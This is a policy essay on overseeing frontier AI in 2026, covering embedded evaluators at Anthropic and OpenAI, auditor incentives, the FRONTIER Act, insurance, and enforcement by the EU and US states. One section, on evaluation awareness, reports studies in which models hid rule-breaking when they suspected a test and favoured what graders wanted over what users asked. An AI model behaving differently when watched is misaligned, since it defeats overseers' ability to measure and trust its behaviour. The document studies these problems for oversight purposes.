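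CAISI also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and closer ties to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. A bill to establish the centre in law, making it harder for a president to reshape, passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

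Critics of government oversight often say that officials lack the expertise for it, and in the United States in 2026 they have a point. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser on AI, says that nobody he knows in the Trump administration has frontier AI experience. He adds that for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model, CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order and could not even talk to other agencies.

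But these were government decisions, and the government could have made others. It hired a director with the right experience, then fired him. UK AISI shows that a government can hire capable testers if it pays for them and lets them publish. METR, a non-profit, received commitments of about $71 million in six months, equal to seven years of CAISI's budget. Skilled testers are scarce, but a government that spends trillions of dollars a year could afford many more of them.

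Private testers also have gaps in their knowledge. After spending weeks investigating the largest known case of many agents working together, Greenblatt said researchers lacked good ways to understand such groups. The science is young, so governments would be learning it along with everyone else.

In June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. Even a well-staffed agency would struggle to learn much about a model in that time. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, argues that assessing models so quickly would take a great deal of public expertise, and that governments should invest in it now. Testers who were inside a company during training would already know the model when the 30 days began.

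### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with near-employee access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR that access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

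METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, but mostly through documents. In a 2025 pilot, it read internal papers, sent written questions and interviewed key staff. For its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer with a company laptop can look for things that nobody thought to mention, instead of only following up on what the company has written down and handed over.

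Between 12 August and 29 October, METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says this project was separate from the embedded-evaluator promise, but it gives the best idea so far of what deep access can produce. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

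METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. By those estimates, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research is a doubling, and the company was close enough that people could disagree about whether it had reached the threshold, depending on how they read uncertain evidence.

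METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could hardly have disputed Anthropic's interpretation of its own threshold.

Judgement mattered as much as access. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company to the same degree, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A less experienced inspector with the same access might have reported the 12-fold figure as a main finding.

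The public has to trust METR on much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. He may be right, but the deletions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular deletion serves. A government agency could read the full version in confidence and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

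Under the embedded arrangement, METR has more freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. The company can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

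### OpenAI's version

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace and procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Most of the work was still to come at that point.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer in training, tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
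| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is agreed in outline | Terms depend on the study |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour; six weeks on site | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

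OpenAI's outside evaluators have much narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This would probably make an engineer hesitate to report a rushed test.

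Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps office rumours out of the published findings, but it gives OpenAI control over some of the most useful evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

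OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the investigations OpenAI has agreed to are useful but limited. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it can't decide to look at a different run.

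Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially, and METR would damage its reputation by being lenient with any company. But Ramos asks how companies select evaluators, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors raises the same question, because banks do not choose their supervisors. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks.

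Companies have good reasons to limit the information outsiders can take away. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would attract more determined thieves, so evaluators would need better security if they were given wider access.

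### When the model knows it is being watched

Full access would not solve the problem researchers call evaluation awareness, in which models behave differently when they recognise a test. This problem has no close equivalent in sport or factory inspection.

In 2025 a team led by Joe Needham gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Several generations of more capable models have followed.

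There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of such behaviour in tests of OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this belief, models broke the rules less when they thought they were being tested and more when they didn't. So some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

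Test results can be misleading if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and behaves the same way in tests, except that it never misbehaves when it recognises one. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of runs. If its successor behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95% of tests, they will see it in 0.5%. The published misbehaviour rate would fall to a quarter of its earlier level, although the successor was no better in real use.

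In February 2026, Apollo decided against a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested that the results would have been a poor guide to its real behaviour. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what the user asked for.

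A public agency has no advantage here over a private auditor, since the model reacts to signs of a test, whoever runs it. Standard tests may make the problem worse, because their similarity makes them easier to recognize. The secret tests that Hassabis wants would not solve this, because a question new to the model can still look like an exam question. And if a developer needs a good score to release a model, it has little commercial reason to find out whether the score was genuine.

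Testers can make their tests more realistic, or they can study what a model does in real work. Studying real work requires records of internal use, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's internal use, and METR will search the records of a real training run. But a model that expects someone to read its logs may be careful in real work too, and the rarest and worst behaviour may not appear in the records. Goodfire's method, which analyses a model's internal workings, could eventually show whether a model suspects a test even when its written output doesn't mention it.

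Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing and verification has outpaced the science. She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that they find it hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the standard tests for it. She therefore wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other researchers can dispute it and develop better methods. Anthropic's decision to remove most of METR's best evidence is hard to reconcile with this. Until the science improves, an overseer's verdict on a model will be partly a matter of opinion, whether the overseer is the company, METR or a government.

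## Who chooses and pays the auditor

When an audit depends on judgement, the auditor can use that judgement to please whoever pays, and an experiment in India measured how much difference this makes. In Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The state's High Court set up the system in 1996 and required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

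Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state regulator. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and chose about half of them at random for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
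- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool. Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000, although an honest audit of a textile factory, the commonest kind, cost about 40,000.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

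The colleges also secretly checked some of the factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported soot and dust at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit in 73% of factories, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Many auditors had apparently invented their readings, which fits with audit prices too low to cover the cost of real ones.

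Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system passed about 29 more readings in every 100 than the colleges did. The reform cut that gap by about 80%, to between five and six per 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully when the factory had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

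The reformed group's factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study.

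Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. If the regulator only raised the fee, a factory could still pay its auditor a little extra to lie. If it only added surprise checks, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors their next contract. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

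The result only partly carries over to AI. A college could measure the same chimney two weeks later and compare the numbers. Similarly, a second evaluator could repeat a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, if the developer kept the same version available. A judgement that a company's safeguards are good enough is much harder to re-check. Research funds also paid for the pool, so the experiment doesn't show how factories would have reacted to a compulsory charge.

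### Credit ratings

Frontier AI has far fewer audit customers than Gujarat had, and in that respect it looks more like the market for credit ratings. A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds pays an agency such as Moody's to judge how likely it is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how conflicts of interest affect credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that both judged collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of loans). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and another paid by investors. The ratings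 differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business to lose.

Reforms have mostly left this arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their work upfront, which made it harder for a borrower to withhold payment over a bad rating. Two years later the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate some complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

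### How independent verification works

Several plans for overseeing AI rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private auditors that California's expert panel recommended. The basic scheme has these steps:

1. Government decides what level of safety developers must reach, without telling them how to reach it.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that they can test for that outcome.
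3. The licensed organisations compete for developers' business.
4. An IVO examines a developer and certifies it if it meets the standard.
5. The certificate has a legal effect. The developer may need it in order to operate, or may be able to use it as a defence in court.
6. Government withdraws the licence of an IVO whose certificates turn out to be unreliable.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for private testing before criticising it. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules go out of date. They say private testers would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to improve their methods.

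The scheme has three well-known versions. Under the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision. Joining is optional, and developers that join gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's organisation, turned Ball's idea into model legislation but no longer wants all participation to be optional. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

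A developer can leave a voluntary scheme if the tests become uncomfortable, so the scheme has to offer a reward, usually protection from lawsuits. That protection is dangerous if the IVO is lenient, because the developer then faces neither strict testing nor full claims from the people it harms. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem, but it guarantees the IVOs customers, who will look for the most lenient one. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part of its plan better than the compulsory part.

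Fathom also wants IVOs to test models with their own tools instead of only checking a company's paperwork, and it likens this to a crash test. It wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be separate too. Of the proposals it compares, it considers OpenAI's the weakest on this point. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors, and the government would set the auditing method but not what counts as safe enough.

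### What to reward an auditor for

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han warn in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) that paying auditors for each violation they catch can easily fail, because companies learn how hard each auditor looks and adjust their behaviour. Their analysis uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common and the others die out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government pays auditors a bounty of 10 for each violation they catch, and that a careful auditor spends 3 more on testing than a lax one. Companies with the careful auditor follow the rules because they would be caught otherwise, so the auditor earns no bounties and ends up with −3. Companies with the lax auditor cut corners, but the auditor doesn't look for violations, so it also earns no bounties and ends up with 0. Because the lax auditor does better, auditors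 will learn to be lax.

Bova and his co-authors recommend paying every auditor except those that missed a violation they should have found. Suppose the government pays 10. The careful auditor earns 10 − 3, or 7. The lax auditor earns 10 if nobody discovers what it missed, but if the government discovers it half the time, the lax auditor earns only 5 on average. Being careful pays better as long as the government discovers more than three misses in ten, so somebody must check the auditor's work. Gujarat did this with surprise visits, and most plans for AI have no equivalent.

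### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal plan for IVOs is H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill provides for two kinds of audit.

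| | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Auditor | A competent third party | A licensed IVO, in addition to the third party |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's conduct good enough? |
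| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer |

The bill would give IVOs much better access than most evaluators have now, including to unredacted records, internal systems and staff. An IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it. The annual auditor's fee could not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent.

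These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a good report, but the developer could still change IVOs after a bad one unless the Commerce Department's regulations limited switching. An IVO that expected to lose its contract over a bad report would then have a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee. The bill does let the department order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which comes close to Gujarat's surprise checks. But officials would have to decide to order one, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that one in five of their readings would be measured again.

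The bill's safety standard counts catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Each organisation that applies for an IVO licence proposes its own tests and methods for deciding this, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer could then choose the IVO whose method suited it, even if no IVO falsified anything as the auditors in Gujarat did.

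The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small testing organisations may need some protection, because few would certify a model if a single claim could bankrupt them. But under this bill, a careless IVO would risk little except its licence.

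The threat of losing its licence puts little pressure on an IVO because disasters are rare. Suppose a lax IVO certifies a developer whose models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 5%. If regulators waited for a disaster to expose the IVO, it would probably keep its licence for decades. The bill lets them act sooner, for instance if the IVO departs from its approved plan, but to do so they would have to inspect its work. The June discussion draft put licensing under CAISI, the government's testing centre, and would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill gives licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

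### State laws and the November change

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside auditing. It left other kinds of state law alone, including rules for people who use AI and protections for children, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

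California's expert panel wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Under the July text, a federal court could well have treated that as a new obligation and struck it down. Under the November version, California could probably assign auditors if a court agreed that this gives more protection than letting developers choose their own.

The technology trade group CCIA wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent state rules would be especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development, so the cost to small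 businesses is a weak argument against letting states set stricter audit rules for those companies.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The revised version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which should help Trahan, but any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

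Several states have acted before Congress. Connecticut's law, which the governor signed over CCIA's objections, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Participation is voluntary, and a certificate helps a company in court but does not fully shield it. This is safer than complete immunity because a victim can still win if the certificate was undeserved. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

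Illinois requires audits of frontier developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the July bill would have replaced frontier safety laws in states including Illinois, California and New York with federal rules. The revised version would preserve the Illinois audit requirement to the extent that it is stricter than the federal one.

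California has a law that creates a framework for IVOs, which Newsom signed in September, according to reports. An AI Frontiers essay said that SB 813, a bill backed by Fathom, had failed in this year's session, but the essay appeared before the signing, so the later reports are better evidence. SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It is unclear from the reports whether the new law kept that protection.

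### Whether developers would hire their own referees

AI Frontiers mainly objects that developers would choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that certify them. The small number of developers makes this conflict of interest worse. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 factories a year, so a team that annoyed one of them might lose a fifteenth of its work. If five companies were large enough to need an IVO and one IVO served two of them, losing either could cost it half its income.

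The strongest reply is that American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, yet the evidence suggests that audits improved after 2002, when a public board began to inspect the auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

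An inspector of auditors would probably catch outright negligence. It would have more trouble with an IVO that sincerely used a lenient method, because AI safety has far fewer settled rules than accounting. This is a good reason to also change who chooses the auditor.

### Assigned auditors and a common levy

The simplest reform is for a regulator to choose each developer's auditor from a list of licensed organisations. The auditor could then be strict without the risk of the developer replacing it. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because more auditors applied than the programme needed, and they all measured the same pollutants. Only a few organisations have experience testing AI, and they specialise. A biosecurity group can't take over an investigation of whether a model deceives its developer. A regulator would need to match auditors to risks, choosing at random where several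 could do the work. A developer should be able to object if an auditor has ties to a rival.

Assigning auditors also gives power to whoever assigns them. An administration that disliked a company could send it the harshest auditor every time, so random selection from a qualified list has a political advantage as well as an economic one.

A levy would address the problem of who pays the auditor. Every frontier developer would pay into a fund that pays auditors at a fixed rate. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The levy would be small relative to revenue. If audits of the whole industry cost $200 million a year and the developers together earned $100 billion, it would be 0.2%.

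Neither reform is enough by itself. If developers pay into a common fund but still pick their auditors, an auditor still has to please them to win work. If a regulator picks the auditor but each developer negotiates the fee, a developer can pay too little for thorough testing, as happened under Gujarat's old system. A levy high enough to cover honest testing would prevent this, and random re-testing would show whether the auditors had done the work.

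### Insurance instead of certificates

AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it loses money if it underestimates the danger. Suppose a policy covers damage of $1 billion, and the chance of that damage is 0.5% a year with good safeguards and 2% with poor ones. The insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year in the first case and $20 million in the second. An insurer that believed a careless developer's claims and charged $5 million would lose an average of $15 million a year, while an auditor that believed the same claims would still collect its fee.

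Insurers also have ways to make customers safer. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training, monitor how people drive and invest in research on better headlights. An insurer of AI developers could likewise require security measures or send its own testers. It would probably hire the same organisations that now work as evaluators, but they would answer to a client that wants to know about safety problems.

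Compulsory insurance would work only under a stricter liability law that made developers pay for the harm they cause. At present they generally have to pay only if they failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. AI has few well-established precautions, so victims would often lose. An insurer that expected few successful claims would charge little and have no reason to inspect developers.

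Even under a strict law, insurance would give developers a stronger reason to prevent moderately large accidents than to prevent the worst ones. If a model causes $100 billion in damage and the policy pays up to $1 billion, the insurer has a reason to worry about only the first 1%. LawAI notes that an insurer's capital limits the risk it can take on, and that highly volatile losses require more capital.

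Insurers have also been backing away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, how they manage those models or whether the safeguards they describe exist. So insurers can't tell whether insured companies are taking more risks because somebody else will pay, or whether the riskiest companies are buying the most cover. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still didn't develop a good way to check customers' security. Insurers have asked governments to decide whether their policies can exclude AI risks.

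The retreat is a serious objection to leaving the job to the existing market. It counts less directly against a legal mandate, because CSIS describes the many businesses that use AI, while a mandate would cover a handful of developers. A law could require those developers to let insurers inspect them as a condition of cover. But if no insurer offered a policy, the mandate would amount to a ban, and the government would be under pressure to waive the mandate or provide the insurance itself.

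Cristian Trout (2024) proposes that the government take on the risk directly. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join his AI Disaster Insurance Program, and the government would charge each according to its risk. He prefers this to government backing for private insurers because officials could change developers' incentives without a middleman. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund his later study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). His proposal would solve the shortage of insurers, but officials would have to measure the risk to set the price, so they would need the same inspectors or auditors as any other regulator. He acknowledges that a government, like a company, couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened human existence.

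Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. A developer would sell bonds that pay high interest, and investors would lose their money if a defined disaster happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make such cover compulsory. The price of the bonds would give the public a rough estimate of how dangerous investors considered each developer. The estimate would be poor, though, if investors had only the developer's published reports to go on.

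### How much an audit can establish

An audit can cover anything from a single published model to a whole company, whoever pays for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best that auditors did in early 2026. They rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system | A starting point for all frontier developers |
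| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's position at Anthropic looks close to the second level for the risks it examines. Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is harder to place, because OpenAI limits whom Apollo can talk to and what Apollo can publish. Neither organisation covers all four risks that Brundage and colleagues want audits to address: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An IVO with the access promised in the FRONTIER Act should be able to reach the second level, but nobody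 can yet do an audit that would expose a company determined to deceive its auditor.

People who would benefit from more auditing helped design the levels. The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo, Fathom and an AI insurance company, although being listed does not mean they endorse every claim. Many of them know the practical limits of audits better than most people, and the paper states those limits openly. Still, a government that adopted the levels should get advice from people who would not benefit from more auditing.

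Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose periodic deep reviews, further checks after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring in between. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require an IVO to tell the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval was no longer valid.

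## Who can stop a model, and on what grounds

An auditor can warn that a model is unsafe, but someone else has to decide whether the developer must stop selling it. Penalties range from bad publicity to a ban. The table shows who can already use each penalty and who would gain that power under the main proposals.

| Penalty | In force or dated | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | UK AISI and embedded evaluators publish findings | OpenAI's June plan for outside evaluators |
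| Fine | EU: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California: $1 million per violation. New York from 2027: $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic's June framework, with fines tied to global revenue |
| Loss of certificate or membership | Connecticut's voluntary pilot | The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors; SAFA; Altman's forum |
| Court order against a model | Only under general law | Anthropic's November draft bill |
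| Ban or withdrawal by government | The European Commission; US export controls, as in June 2026 | Amodei's agency; Hassabis's body at its later stage; the California panel's emergency shutdown |

The White House accord gives auditors little power over a model's release, because companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. OpenAI's plan, released eight days before Anthropic's, did not let its evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A private body can expel a member, but expulsion hurts the company only if customers or the law require membership.

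### Europe, California and New York

The European Union has the strongest powers written into law. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the model if the response is inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also restrict access to a model in Europe and fine the provider, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in the table, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

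So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data rather than safety. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. They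 point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

One reason for the slow start is that the rules are new. A Commission official also promised providers a "constructive dialogue," according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fining an American company is politically risky too. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

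A larger problem is that the safety duties apply only once a provider places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI has said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could keep such a model off the European market, but its power over the same model running inside a company in California is unclear.

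California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let the state block a release. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, which gives the voluntary promises some force but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

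New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

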